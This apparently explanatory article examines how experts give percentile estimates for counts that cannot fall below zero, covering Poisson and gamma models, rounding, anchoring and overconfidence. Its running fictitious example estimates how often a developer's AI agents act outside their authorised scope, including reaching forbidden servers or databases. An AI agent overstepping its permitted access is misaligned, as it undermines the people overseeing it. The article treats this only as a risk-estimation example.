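# Estimating counts that cannot fall below zero: bias in expert percentiles and in estimates of AI safety incidents

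## What is an expert asked for when asked for percentiles of a count?

Expert elicitation uses structured questions to obtain a person's uncertain judgement as numbers. Risk analysts use it when they have little data from which to compute a number they need, in fields that include nuclear power, food safety and, more recently, artificial intelligence. The number is often a count of events, such as outbreaks, break-ins or accidents. Analysts commonly ask each expert for a low, a middle and a high value, and if the events are rare, the low value may well be zero. That answer may be exactly right, since a count cannot fall below zero. But it may also be a rounded figure, or a sensible answer to a different question than the analyst intended, and the estimates the analyst computes from it can then be wrong.

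Suppose an analyst asks an expert, "How many times in the coming year will an AI agent at this developer act outside its authorised scope?" The analyst requests the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and the expert answers 1, 4 and 8. The example and all its numbers are fictitious. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision, and its authorised scope is the actions and systems that the people in charge have permitted it.

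### Why analysts ask experts, and why for three percentiles

The obvious alternative to asking an expert is to use records of past events. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) often lacks such records, and its *Guidance on expert knowledge elicitation in food and feed safety risk assessment* (2014) recommends elicitation where evidence is limited, absent, conflicting or of doubtful relevance. In security, records are also hard to use because systems change after they fail. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, give the example of a company that wants to know whether its new security system will fail. The company has no failure data until the system fails, and one failure barely changes the estimate. The company will then change the system, so the earlier judgement describes circumstances that no longer hold. According to *A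 Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), reports of AI incidents are similarly too scarce for robust statistics, and those about older models may not reveal much about new ones.

In a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts questions of this kind. The experts estimated, among other things, how many attackers would attempt a certain type of attack and how many attempts each attacker would make in a year, given AI systems of various abilities. Their estimates of these counts varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. Some of this difference is unsurprising, since a probability must lie between 0 and 1 while a number of attacks has no upper limit.

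EFSA distinguishes judgements of this sort from facts. Two experts who know a fact should give the same number, but two experts judging an uncertain quantity may give different numbers, and each should also say how far off the estimate could be. The number of incidents the developer recorded last year is a fact, while next year's number requires judgement, and a single best guess would not show how uncertain it is.

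A complete statement of an expert's uncertainty about a count would be a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible value. Experts cannot produce one unaided, so EFSA asks the expert for a few points, and the analyst then fits a distribution to them and shows the expert the resulting curve. According to *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021), analysts most often ask for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and sometimes also for the 25th and 75th. The 5th and 95th percentiles enclose a 90% interval, and the 50th is the median, or middle of the distribution.

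A percentile is the value that a quantity has a stated chance of not exceeding, such as 5% for the 5th percentile. Counts move in whole steps, so there may be no value with a chance of exactly 5%. A definition in Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin (2025), in *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, covers this case too:

Q(u) = inf{y : F(y) ≥ u}

Here F(y) is the chance that the quantity is at most y, and Q(u) is the smallest y for which F(y) is at least u. If an expert sees a 2% chance of no incidents and a 7% chance of exactly one, her 5th percentile is 1, because the chance of no incidents is below 5% and the chance of one or fewer is 9%.

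People do not apply the definition this precisely. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan (2019) asked participants in a training course how long a drive to Heathrow airport might take. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident of not exceeding, while others first gave a time they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. Both groups gave about 90 minutes on average, though O'Hagan acknowledges that this was one small sample. His explanation is that people find small probabilities hard to judge and offer a range that seems "very likely" to them, whatever figure the analyst names. If that is right, the expert may mean little more by the 1 than "I would be surprised by fewer".

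Some analysts let the expert choose the confidence level. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses a four-question format: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, the best guess, and the expert's confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the interval contains the true value. If an expert states 90% and divides the remaining 10% evenly between values below and above the interval, her lowest and highest values are in effect her 5th and 95th percentiles.

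### Counts, expected counts and exposure

A count is the whole number of events that occur in a stated period or population. The expected count, which analysts also call the rate, is the average count one would get if the same year were repeated many times with the same agents and safeguards. It is positive but need not be whole, so it could be 0.4 or 2.7.

An expected count depends on exposure, the amount of activity over which the analyst counts events. If the developer's agents work 2 million hours in a year and overstep on average twice per million hours, the expected count is 4. If they work 4 million hours, it is 8, even though the agents behave no worse. An expert asked about "the coming year" must therefore forecast how much the developer will use its agents as well as how they will behave. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* similarly splits attack frequency into the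 number of attackers and the attempts per attacker, because AI may both draw in more attackers and let each of them work faster.

The analyst could instead ask for incidents per million agent-hours, which would fix the exposure. But Hanea and Nane advise against framing a question in terms the expert does not normally use, because the conversion adds considerably to the mental effort. An expert who thinks in weeks between incidents would have to invert a ratio before answering.

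Counts also have a hard lower bound of zero. Hanea and Nane imagine ten healthy coral reefs and an expert whose median for the number that will fall ill is one. The only smaller whole number is zero, so the expert has to give zero as the 5th percentile. But most analysts treat a count as if it could take any value on a continuous scale, where a 5th percentile of zero would imply a 5% chance of a negative number of diseased reefs. Hanea and Nane therefore want the outer percentiles to differ from the bounds. The problem comes from the continuous scale. Under the definition that Perepolkin and colleagues use, a whole-number count can have a 5th percentile of zero if the chance of no event is large enough.

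### The Poisson distribution

An expert who knew the expected count exactly could still not say how many incidents next year will bring. The Poisson distribution describes how counts scatter around a known expected count when events occur independently of one another and at a steady pace. For a rate λ, the chance of no event at all is

P(0) = exp(−λ)

where exp(−λ) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −λ. The reasoning behind it is short. With an expected count of 2 a year, the chance of an incident on any one day is about 2/365, and a year without incidents requires 365 quiet days in a row. Multiplying the chance of a quiet day, 1 − 2/365, by itself 365 times gives 13.5%. Cutting the year into ever shorter pieces brings the result to exp(−2), which is also 13.5% after rounding. The chance of no event is 61% for an expected count of 0.5, 37% for 1 and 1.8% for 4.

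The probability of exactly k events is P(k) = λᵏ exp(−λ) / k!, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. With λ = 4, the chance of one incident or none is 9.2%, so the 5th percentile is 1. The median is 4. The chance of seven incidents or fewer is 94.9%, just under 95%, so the 95th percentile is 8. The expert gave these same three answers, and she could have done so with no doubt about the rate.

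### The same answer read in two ways

The expert may have read "How many times will an agent act outside its scope?" as a question about the count that will occur or about the expected count, which is set by the underlying rate at which this developer's agents do so. Percentiles of the expected count reflect only uncertainty about that rate, while percentiles of the count also reflect chance variation.

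The table compares two experts. One is sure that the expected count is 4. The other gives a 25% chance that it is 1, a 50% chance that it is 4 and a 25% chance that it is 8. Each cell lists the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

| Belief about the expected count | Percentiles of the expected count | Percentiles of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 1, 4, 8 |
| 1, 4 or 8 | 1, 4, 8 | 0, 4, 10 |

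Both experts can truthfully answer 1, 4 and 8, the first about the count and the second about the expected count. If the analyst reads the second expert's answer as describing the count, the interval will be too narrow at both ends, and the analyst will put the chance that nothing happens at 2% when it should be about 10%. For a Poisson count with an uncertain rate, the variance of the count is the mean of the rate, which reflects chance, plus the variance of the rate, which reflects uncertainty about the rate. For the second expert, these are 4.25 and 6.19.

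*Incorporating Expert Opinion on Observable Quantities into Statistical Models* (2023) sorts elicitation methods into those that ask for the distribution of the outcome itself and those that ask for its expected value together with the expert's uncertainty about that value. Perepolkin and colleagues add a hybrid that records uncertainty and variability separately. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) reports a school of thought that experts should be asked only about quantities they could in principle observe. This would allow questions about a year's count but not about an expected count, although asking directly about an expected count is defensible in simple models because it is a long-run average of counts people do observe. Falconer and colleagues note that questions about observable values save the expert from having to think about an abstract parameter but take the analyst more time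 and work.

For the developer's agents, each choice has a practical advantage. A predicted count can be compared at the end of the year with the number of incidents anyone noticed. Percentiles of an expected count are easier to reuse, because they double when exposure doubles and the rate per hour stays the same. Percentiles of the count itself do not scale this way; if the expert is certain of the rate, doubling the exposure changes them from 1, 4 and 8 to 4, 8 and 13.

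Analysts do not always make clear to the expert whether they want percentiles of the mean or of the outcome. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the intervals represent uncertainty about the mean, and the calculation leaves out "run-to-run outcome variability". The instructions for language models that play the part of experts tell them to express how confident they are in the estimate and to disregard variance within a population. But the template for human experts asks what the lowest plausible value "will be", which sounds more like a question about an outcome, so what the expert estimates depends largely on how the analyst fills in the blank. The paper also acknowledges that intervals around the mean probably understate total risk where rare, extreme outcomes account for much of the harm.

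In principle, an analyst could ask about the count and work back to the rate. *Elicitability* (2025) treats the number of borrowers who default as a Poisson count and points out that a person's full distribution over the count determines exactly one distribution over the default rate. Three percentiles of the count, each a whole number, determine much less. An expert who is certain that the rate is 4 will answer 1, 4 and 8, and so will an expert who is certain that it is 4.6.

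An analyst who wants the expected count can ask for it directly: "Imagine many years like the coming one, with the same agents, safeguards and amount of use. What would be the average number of such acts per year?"

### What counts as an incident

An incident is an event that meets a definition fixed before the analyst asks the question, whether or not anyone detects it. "Act outside its authorised scope" is a loose definition, and an expert who privately tightens it changes the quantity she is estimating. She also changes it if she considers only detected acts. If the agents overstep independently 8 times a year on average and monitoring catches one in four of these acts, her expected count is then 2 instead of 8. How much a developer's staff can see is a separate difficulty.

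She may also count only the acts that cause harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* distinguishes a hazard, the source of a risk, from a harm, the adverse outcome that results from it, and many events that involve a hazard cause no harm. For example, an agent that tries to open a forbidden server but is blocked by a firewall has acted outside its scope without damaging anything. If one act in ten does damage, the expected count of harmful acts is 0.8. The chance of a year without any incident is then 0.03% if all acts count, 13.5% if only detected acts count and 45% if only harmful acts count, although the agents behave the same way in each case.

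Events with a common cause raise a different problem. One mistaken permission setting may let forty agents into the same forbidden database in an afternoon, and the expert cannot tell from the question whether to count one incident or forty. Suppose the 8 acts a year come from an average of two such faults, with four acts each. The expected number of acts is still 8, but the chance of a year without any is now the chance of a year without faults, which is exp(−2), or 13.5%. If the acts were independent, it would be 0.03%. The Poisson distribution may therefore fit the faults but be badly wrong for the acts. An analyst can ask about the faults alone with "How many separate faults will lead at least one agent to use a system it has no permission to use, whether or not anyone notices?" If the analyst also needs the number of acts, they have to ask how many each fault tends to produce.

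## When is zero the correct lowest percentile?

To find her 5th percentile for a count, an expert can start at zero. If the chance of no event is already 5% or more, her 5th percentile is zero. If it is lower, she has to move up to one event or beyond. The same holds for any percentile p:

Q(p) = 0 exactly when P(0) ≥ p

where P(0) is the chance that no event occurs. The rule is exact for every count, with no rounding involved. An expert who correctly gives zero as her 5th percentile therefore believes that the chance of a year without incidents is at least 5%, but it could be 6% or 96%.

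### Thresholds for a Poisson count

For a Poisson count with a known rate λ, the chance of no events is exp(−λ), so the condition becomes λ ≤ −ln(p), where ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the largest expected count at which zero is the correct percentile. The last column converts that count into the average time between events, assuming the question covers one year.

| Percentile | Largest expected count | Average time between events |
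|---|---|---|
| 5th | 3.00 | 4.0 months |
| 10th | 2.30 | 5.2 months |
| 25th | 1.39 | 8.7 months |
| 50th | 0.69 | 17.3 months |

An expert who is sure that a developer's agents overstep their authorised scope 2.5 times a year on average should give zero as the 5th percentile of the yearly count and one as the 10th. Zeros from surveys that ask for different percentiles are therefore not comparable.

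The thresholds apply to the expected count over the whole period, so whether zero is correct also depends on exposure. If agents overstep twice per million hours of work, zero is the correct 5th percentile up to about 1.5 million hours. At 2 million hours the expected count is 4 and the 5th percentile is 1. An expected count of 4 a year is 1 a quarter, which gives a 37% chance of a quarter with no incidents, so the 5th, 10th and 25th percentiles for the quarter are all zero. An analyst who added up the 5th percentiles of four such quarters would get zero for the year, although the correct figure is 1.

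The threshold is higher when events share a common cause. Suppose again that each faulty permission setting leads to four unauthorised acts. No acts occur in a year without faults, so zero remains the correct 5th percentile as long as the expected number of faults is at most 3.00. An expert could therefore expect about 12 acts a year and still be right to answer zero.

The chance of at least one event can never exceed the expected count, even when events cluster and the count does not follow a Poisson distribution. Anyone whose expected count is 0.95 or less must therefore put the chance of no event at 5% or more, so zero is their only correct 5th percentile.

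Hanea and Nane's objection that a zero implies a chance of a negative count does not apply if each whole number stands for an interval on the continuous scale. Yamauchi, Kobayashi and Sugasawa (2024), in *Flexible Bayesian Quantile Regression for Counts via Generative Modeling*, model counts such as days in hospital this way. In their model, a count of 3 corresponds to any value above 2 and up to 3, and a count of 0 to any value above −1 and up to 0. The values below zero only spread out the probability of a zero count and do not represent negative numbers of days. A percentile of the count is the continuous percentile rounded up to the next whole number. Continuous percentiles of −0.9 and −0.1 both become zero, so an analyst given only the expert's zero cannot tell where in that interval the expert's continuous percentile lies.

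### When an expected count can be zero

The condition is much stricter if the analyst asks about the expected count. An expected count cannot be negative and is zero only if the event is impossible, so its 5th percentile is zero only if the expert thinks there is at least a 5% chance that the event is impossible under the circumstances in question. Believing that the event is very rare is not enough. An incident that happens once a century on average has an expected count of 0.01 a year, and an expert who is sure of that figure should give 0.01 for every percentile.

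Engineers sometimes argue that a failure may be impossible. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider fault-tolerant systems with two components, called channels. One channel is conventionally engineered. They presume that it contains faults, so one can claim only that it is reliable. The other is extremely simple and engineers have analysed it extensively, which makes it plausible that it is perfect and will never fail.

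Assessors assign a probability to perfection even for the simple channel. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues use this probability to limit the chance that the whole system fails when needed. That chance is at most the first channel's chance of failure multiplied by the chance that the second channel is not perfect. With illustrative values of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the limit is 1 in 100,000. An assessor who gives the second channel a 1% chance of being imperfect gives a 99% probability to its failure rate being exactly zero, so zero is the correct value for her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of that rate.

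Zhao and colleagues restrict this argument to channels simple enough that they might be perfect. An AI agent that can write and run its own code is far from simple, so the argument gives little reason to believe that it cannot overstep its scope. The agent's circumstances may give a better reason. If the expert sees a 10% chance that the developer will withdraw all its agents before the year begins, and so a 10% chance of no exposure, her 5th percentile for the expected count is zero. The analyst can exclude this case by fixing the amount of use in the question. A physical barrier might also make some incidents impossible. For example, an agent on a machine with no network connection cannot log in to an outside server, but the expert would also have to consider whether somebody might connect the machine during the year.

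A small chance of impossibility can affect the two kinds of percentile differently. Let π be the probability that the event is impossible, and suppose the count is otherwise Poisson with a known rate λ. Then

P(0) = π + (1 − π) exp(−λ)

If λ is 4 and π is 4%, the chance of no event is 5.8%, so the expert would be right to give zero as the 5th percentile of the count. But the probability that the expected count is zero is only 4%, so the correct 5th percentile for the expected count is 4.

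### When the expert is unsure of the rate

An expert may be quite unsure of the rate without thinking it could be zero. Her chance of no event is then the average of exp(−λ) over the rates she considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she considers rates of 1 and 5 equally likely, this average is 18.7%. If she were certain of a rate of 3, the mean of the two, it would be 5.0%. Rates below the mean raise the chance of no event more than rates equally far above the mean lower it. For a given mean, uncertainty about the rate can therefore only increase the chance of no event, and zero may be the correct 5th percentile even when the mean rate is well above the threshold of 3.00.

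Analysts often describe uncertainty about a rate with a gamma distribution, a family of curves over the positive numbers. It has two parameters, a shape k and a scale s, and its density, the height of the curve at each rate, is proportional to

λᵏ⁻¹ exp(−λ/s)

A gamma distribution with shape k and scale s has mean ks and variance ks². If k is greater than 1, the density curve starts at zero height and peaks at a positive rate. If k is less than 1, the curve rises without limit as the rate approaches zero, which places much of the probability on very low rates. Both cases give no probability to a rate of exactly zero, so no percentile of a gamma-distributed expected count is zero.

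The choice of this family is partly a matter of convenience. As *Ratio of counts vs ratio of rates in Poisson processes* (2020) explains, the Poisson formula has the same structure as a gamma density if one treats the count as fixed and the rate as the variable. The two therefore combine easily. Multiplying the gamma density by exp(−λ) gives exp(−λ(1 + 1/s)) in place of exp(−λ/s), which is again a gamma curve, but with scale s/(1+s). The chance of no event is the area under this new curve. The area under an unscaled gamma curve is proportional to its scale raised to the power k, so the new area is the ratio of the two scales, 1/(1+s), raised to that power:

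P(0) = (1+s)⁻ᵏ

The 5th percentile of a count can be zero even when the 5th percentile of the expected count is not. *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference* (2009) describes a hypothetical expert who estimates how often a bank will suffer a certain type of loss. She gives an expected count of 0.5 a year and a two-thirds chance that the true rate lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The gamma distribution that fits these statements has a shape of about 3.407 and a scale of about 0.147. The formula then gives a 63% chance of a year without losses. Her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for next year's count should be 0, 0 and 2, but the 5th percentile of her expected count is about 0.15, or one loss every six or seven years.

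The paper also simulates 15 years of losses at a true rate of 0.6 a year, and seven of those years have no losses. Years without events are common at such rates, so an expert who gave a positive 5th percentile for the annual count would be wrong.

### Two experts who both answer zero

Suppose two experts estimate how many times a developer's agents will overstep next year, and both estimates have a mean of 2. Expert A's uncertainty about the rate follows a gamma distribution with k = 4 and s = 0.5, and expert B's follows one with k = 0.5 and s = 4. The table lists the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles that follow from their beliefs and, for comparison, those of an expert who is certain that the rate is 2.

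| Expert | Chance of no event | Percentiles of the count | Percentiles of the expected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of 2 | 0.14 | 0, 2, 5 | 2, 2, 2 |
| A | 0.20 | 0, 2, 5 | 0.68, 1.84, 3.88 |
| B | 0.45 | 0, 1, 8 | 0.008, 0.91, 7.68 |

Experts A and B are both right to give exactly zero as the 5th percentile of the count, so a zero is not in itself evidence of bias. But their identical answers hide a large difference in their beliefs about low rates. Expert A sees a 5% chance that the agents overstep less often than about once every 18 months, while Expert B sees a 5% chance that they do so less often than once every 127 years.

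B's beliefs are close to what an analyst would write down for someone who knows the mean and little else, although they may look extreme. In *Constrained Noninformative Priors*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Atwood (1994) looked for the least informative distribution with a given mean. He measured the rate on a square-root scale, where estimates from data scatter by about the same amount whatever the true rate is, and chose the flattest distribution with the required mean. For a Poisson rate, the result is a gamma distribution with a shape of one half. When the mean is 2, this is exactly expert B's distribution.

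Atwood also gives an intuitive measure of the information in such a distribution, which is equivalent to observing half an event in a period of 1/(2λ₀), where λ₀ is the mean. For expert B, that is half an event in three months. Expert A's distribution is equivalent to observing four events in two years. Both distributions have a mean of 2 events a year, but expert A's contains much more information.

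However, an analyst who assigns a shape of one half by default should not treat the very low 5th percentile as something the expert said. Kerman, in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, points out that the usual default distributions can push an estimate's percentiles towards the boundary, especially when few events have occurred. Expert B's 0.008 is her own judgement only if she would agree that rates this low are as likely as the curve implies.

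The shape also determines how far the threshold for a correct zero moves. For a gamma distribution with mean m, the scale is m/k, and the 5th percentile of the count is zero as long as

m ≤ k(20^(1/k) − 1)

With expert A's shape of 4, zero is the correct lowest percentile for means up to 4.46. The limit rises to 19 with a shape of 1, and to 199.5 with expert B's shape of one half. Someone with expert B's shape could expect almost 200 incidents a year and still correctly answer zero, because she also sees a considerable chance that the rate is close to zero. A high mean therefore doesn't show that the zero is wrong unless the analyst also knows how sure the expert is of the rate.

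The difference between the experts matters when the analyst applies their beliefs to a larger exposure. If the developer uses its agents ten times as much and the rate per hour stays the same, the scales become 5 and 40. The chance of no event falls to 0.08% for expert A but only to 16% for expert B. Expert A's 5th percentile for the count is now 6, while expert B's is still zero. An analyst who had only the original 5th percentiles, both zero, could not have predicted this difference.

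The other two answers, the median and the 95th percentile, only partly show how sure an expert is of the rate. Expert B's median is lower than expert A's and her 95th percentile is higher, which suggests that she is less sure. But expert A gives the same three answers, 0, 2 and 5, as the expert who is certain that the rate is 2, even though the 5th percentile for the expected count is 0.68 for expert A and 2 for the other expert.

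*Incorporating Expert Opinion on Observable Quantities into Statistical Models* describes a similar difficulty with survival times, which, unlike counts, can take any positive value. It compares four gamma distributions with the same median survival but shapes ranging from 1 to 100, and warns that small changes in the percentiles can greatly change how informative the fitted distribution is, for reasons that may not be clear to the expert. Percentiles of counts can only change by whole numbers, so a change in belief that would slightly shift a percentile of a survival time may not change the expert's answers at all.

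## Why do experts answer zero when their other answers imply more?

Suppose an expert gives 0, 10 and 15 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the number of times a developer's agents will overstep next year. If she were certain that the expected count is 10, the correct answers would be 5, 10 and 15. Her median and 95th percentile match that belief, but it implies a chance of only about 1 in 22,000 of a year without incidents. Uncertainty about the expected count does not easily explain the zero either. If that uncertainty followed a gamma distribution, making it large enough for zero to be correct would also push the 95th percentile far above 15.

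An expert who gives 0, 10 and 15 as her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles may still have a good reason for the zero. Her answers are right if she sees a 5% chance that the developer will withdraw its agents before the year begins, and otherwise expects 10 incidents. Three percentiles aren't enough to tell whether she thought of this or simply wrote down the smallest number available. Asking for more percentiles can settle it, as the table shows for three experts who all have a median of 10 and a 95th percentile of 15.

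| Expert | 1st percentile | 5th percentile | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that the expected count is 10 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Sees a 5% chance of withdrawal | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Gives the lowest possible value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Giving the lowest possible value

An expert may take "5th percentile" to mean the lowest number that could occur, which for a count is nearly always zero. She would then answer zero for any low percentile the analyst asks about. Repeated zeros are evidence of this misreading only if the correct 10th percentile is above zero. If the expected count is 2, for example, zero is the correct answer for the 1st, 5th and 10th percentiles.

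Some elicitation formats do ask for the lowest value. In *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2016) used one that asks for the lowest, highest and most likely values. The analyst divides the range into four intervals, and the expert gives a probability for each. A lowest value of zero is harmless in this format, because the expert can still give the bottom interval a tiny probability. But answering zero when asked for the 5th percentile implies at least a 5% chance that the true value is zero. Clinicians may not notice the difference. All but one of the seven urologists and oncologists whom Grigore and colleagues interviewed rated their familiarity with statistics as only "fair", and none had ever quantified a judgement or its uncertainty.

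Experiments have given conflicting results on how much notice people take of the stated percentage. Answers to O'Hagan's question about the drive to Heathrow suggested that they take little. But when Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, asked students for intervals that would contain a country's population with 50%, 75% or 100% certainty, the intervals widened as the required certainty rose. This may be because each student worked at all three levels and could compare them, while O'Hagan compared the first answers of different people. If so, an expert who has to give the 1st, 5th and 10th percentiles in a row may start to distinguish them only because the analyst has asked for all three. Asking separate groups of experts for one low percentile each would be a cleaner test.

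### Counts, rounding and very rare events

A zero needs more explanation when the analyst has asked for the expected count, which is zero only if the event is impossible. Suppose the expert gives a 25% chance that the expected count is 0.4, a 50% chance that it is 1 and a 25% chance that it is 3. Her 5th percentile should be 0.4, but she might arrive at zero in several ways. The table shows her lowest answer for one year and for ten times the exposure at the same rate per hour.

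| What the expert does | One year | Ten times the exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question as asked | 0.4 | 4 |
| Answers about the count | 0 | 2 |
| Rounds to a whole number | 0 | 4 |
| Gives the lowest possible value | 0 | 0 |

Inviting decimals would also help to separate these cases. An expert who had rounded could now answer 0.4, while one who was thinking of the count itself would still answer zero. Her 95th percentile is another clue, since it would be 3 if she meant the expected count and 4 if she meant the count itself.

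Some experts may also treat a small chance as none. That would not explain this expert's zero, because even an expected count of 0.4 gives a 33% chance of at least one incident. The explanation is more plausible for an incident that happens once in 50 years, which has an expected count of 0.02 and a chance of about 2% in any one year. An expert who dismisses the 2% as "it won't happen" will give a 0% chance of an incident and may answer zero for any exposure. If she had only rounded 0.02 to a whole number, she would answer 2 when exposure increased a hundredfold.

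Research on rounding mostly concerns percentages. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), Manski and Molinari examined answers to the Health and Retirement Study, which asks older Americans for the percent chance of events such as losing a job or moving to a nursing home. They found strong evidence of rounding, and some people rounded more than others. In *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (2018), Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari extended the work to seven waves of the survey between 2002 and 2014, each with 22 to 38 such questions. Answers clustered at multiples of 5 and 10, but about half the respondents rounded less near the ends of the scale than in the middle, and only about 5% did the reverse.

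This counts against the idea that people generally treat small chances as none, since many evidently care about the difference between 1% and 5%. But many zeros could still be false, because anyone who rounds to the nearest 5% will report every chance below 2.5% as 0%. Giustinelli and colleagues also found less rounding among respondents with more education and higher cognitive scores, which suggests but does not establish that experts round less than the general public.

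Manski and Molinari proposed that people may round either to simplify what they tell the interviewer or to convey that they know the answer only roughly. An expert on AI incidents who rounds to simplify has a number such as 0.4 in mind and can give it if the analyst asks for decimals. If she has only a vague sense that the rate could be very low, the decimal she gives will mean little. It is also unclear whether experts round expected counts the way they round percentages. Incidents come in whole numbers, so an expert may round 0.4 to 0 because "0.4 incidents" sounds odd to her.

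### Anchoring and the choice of categories

Experts who start from one number and adjust it tend to adjust too little, a bias psychologists call anchoring. Falconer and colleagues report that experts who start from higher numbers give higher estimates. For a count, zero is an obvious place to start. If the correct 5th percentile is 5, an expert who works up from zero may stop at 1 or 2, while one who works down from her median of 10 may stop at 8.

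Anchoring can explain a lowest percentile that is too low or too high, so it explains little unless the analyst knows where the expert started. It also fits small positive answers better than exact zeros, because an expert who started from zero and answered zero would not have adjusted at all. An analyst could test for anchoring by asking half the experts for the lowest percentile first and the other half for the median first. If the first group starts from zero and the second from their medians, the first group should give lower values for the lowest percentile. Experts who simply report the lowest possible value would answer zero in either order.

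The way the analyst divides the possible counts into categories can also produce a zero. Falconer and colleagues describe a tendency to spread probability too evenly over whatever categories the analyst offers, so that unlikely ones get too much. In a model of this bias, *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* combines the expert's actual support for an event with a prior belief that all the categories are equally likely. With n categories, a simple version is

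stated probability = (1 − w) × supported probability + w/n

where w is the weight on the equal split. Suppose an expert is certain that the expected count is 10, which gives almost no support to a year without incidents, and suppose that w is 0.2. If the analyst offers the categories "none", "1 to 5", "6 to 10" and "more than 10", she will give "none" a probability of 0.2/4, or 5%. That is just enough to make zero the 5th percentile that the analyst computes from her answers. If "none" is one of ten categories, it gets only 2%, and the 5th percentile is above zero.

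How closely real judgements follow such a formula probably depends on the setting. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a preregistered replication of a 2003 experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, supported the effect of categories but found it more dependent on context than expected. The effect can also mislead an analyst who checks a zero by asking for the chance of a year with no incidents, because that question offers just two categories, "none" and "at least one". With the same weight of 0.2, the expert would now answer 10%, which appears to confirm a zero that her beliefs do not support.

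### Overconfidence in interval estimates

The best-known finding about percentile answers points in the opposite direction, to overconfidence. People's intervals contain the true value less often than they claim. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked people for low and high estimates of quantities such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight, with a stated certainty that the true value lay between them. The true value fell between the estimates much less often than stated. People were much less overconfident when they chose between two possible answers to a question.

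Part of the effect can arise because people vary in how wide they make their intervals, even if the widths are right on average. For a normally distributed quantity, if half of someone's 90% intervals are 50% too wide and half are 50% too narrow, the intervals will contain the true value only 79% of the time, because widening an interval adds less coverage than narrowing it removes. But Soll and Klayman found that the main cause is intervals that are systematically too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should be. For a normal distribution, a 90% interval of that width contains the true value 49% of the time, and what the person calls the 5th percentile is really about the 26th. *True Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, which used knowledge questions, real financial time series and artificial charts, also found a bias that random error cannot explain. It found stable differences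 between people too, so a narrow interval may reflect the person as well as the question.

Experts can be overconfident too. Falconer and colleagues cite cases in which as few as 65% of experts' 95% intervals contained the true value. According to *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, the extreme percentiles lie too close to the centre. It also reports that researchers have found overconfidence both in forecasts of real quantities and in answers to knowledge questions.

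Hansson and colleagues showed how strongly overconfidence depends on the task. They split 40 students into two equal groups. The first group produced intervals for the populations of countries drawn at random from a list of 188, with 40 countries at each of the three levels of certainty. The second group saw these intervals and judged the probability that each contained the true population. Their probabilities exceeded the share of intervals that did contain it by about 10 percentage points. The first group was significantly more overconfident. When the second group then produced their own intervals, they became about as overconfident as the first. Winman, Hansson and Juslin, in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), reported two further experiments in which overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged how likely the same intervals were to contain the quantity.

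Hansson and colleagues attribute the difference to the small number of cases people can recall. When asked about Burma's population, a person might think of three other Asian countries and use the smallest and largest of their populations as the ends of a 100% interval. Burma is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth among the four, so its population falls inside this interval only half the time. Their computer simulation gave the same figure. When people judge an interval someone else has chosen, they can recall a few countries and report what share of them falls inside. That share is imprecise in a small sample, but it is nearly right on average.

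### Narrow intervals and low zeros

Overconfidence makes the lowest percentile too high, whereas an unjustified zero makes it too low. In the earlier example, an expert is certain that the expected count is 10, so she should answer 5, 10 and 15. If she is overconfident and makes her interval 40% as wide as it should be, she answers 8, 10 and 12. If she instead gives the lowest possible value for the 5th percentile, she answers 0, 10 and 15.

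She can also make both mistakes at once and answer 0, 10 and 12. Her interval is then wider than the correct one, so anyone who looked only at its width would think her too cautious. But the count exceeds 12 about 21% of the time, and it should exceed her 95th percentile at most 5% of the time. Extending the interval down to 0 barely offsets this, because counts below 5 are rare at this rate.

Even when zero is the correct 5th percentile, it can hide overconfidence at the upper end. Because no count can fall below zero, a 90% interval that starts there misses only when the count exceeds its upper end. If that upper end is a correct 95th percentile, the interval contains the count at least 95% of the time. An expert whose 90% intervals all start at zero and contain the count 90% of the time may look perfectly calibrated, but her 95th percentiles are too low.

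The small-sample explanation accounts for narrow intervals better than for unjustified zeros. With an expected count of 4, the correct 5th percentile of the yearly count is 1, and an expert who remembers four typical years has only a 7% chance of remembering one without incidents. The lowest count she remembers will usually be above that percentile. The explanation works better if the analyst has asked for the expected count. If the expected count is 2, there is a 44% chance that at least one of the four remembered years had no incidents, and the expert may give that year's zero as her low estimate of the average.

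The errors at the two ends can have different causes, so one adjustment is unlikely to fix both. Widening the 0-to-12 interval equally in both directions would improve its upper end but push its lower end below zero. Jonathan Baron, a psychologist quoted in *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), regards overconfidence as a psychological problem that no mathematical method will fix consistently, though he thinks changes in how people approach the task might help a lot.

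### How far the experiments apply to small counts

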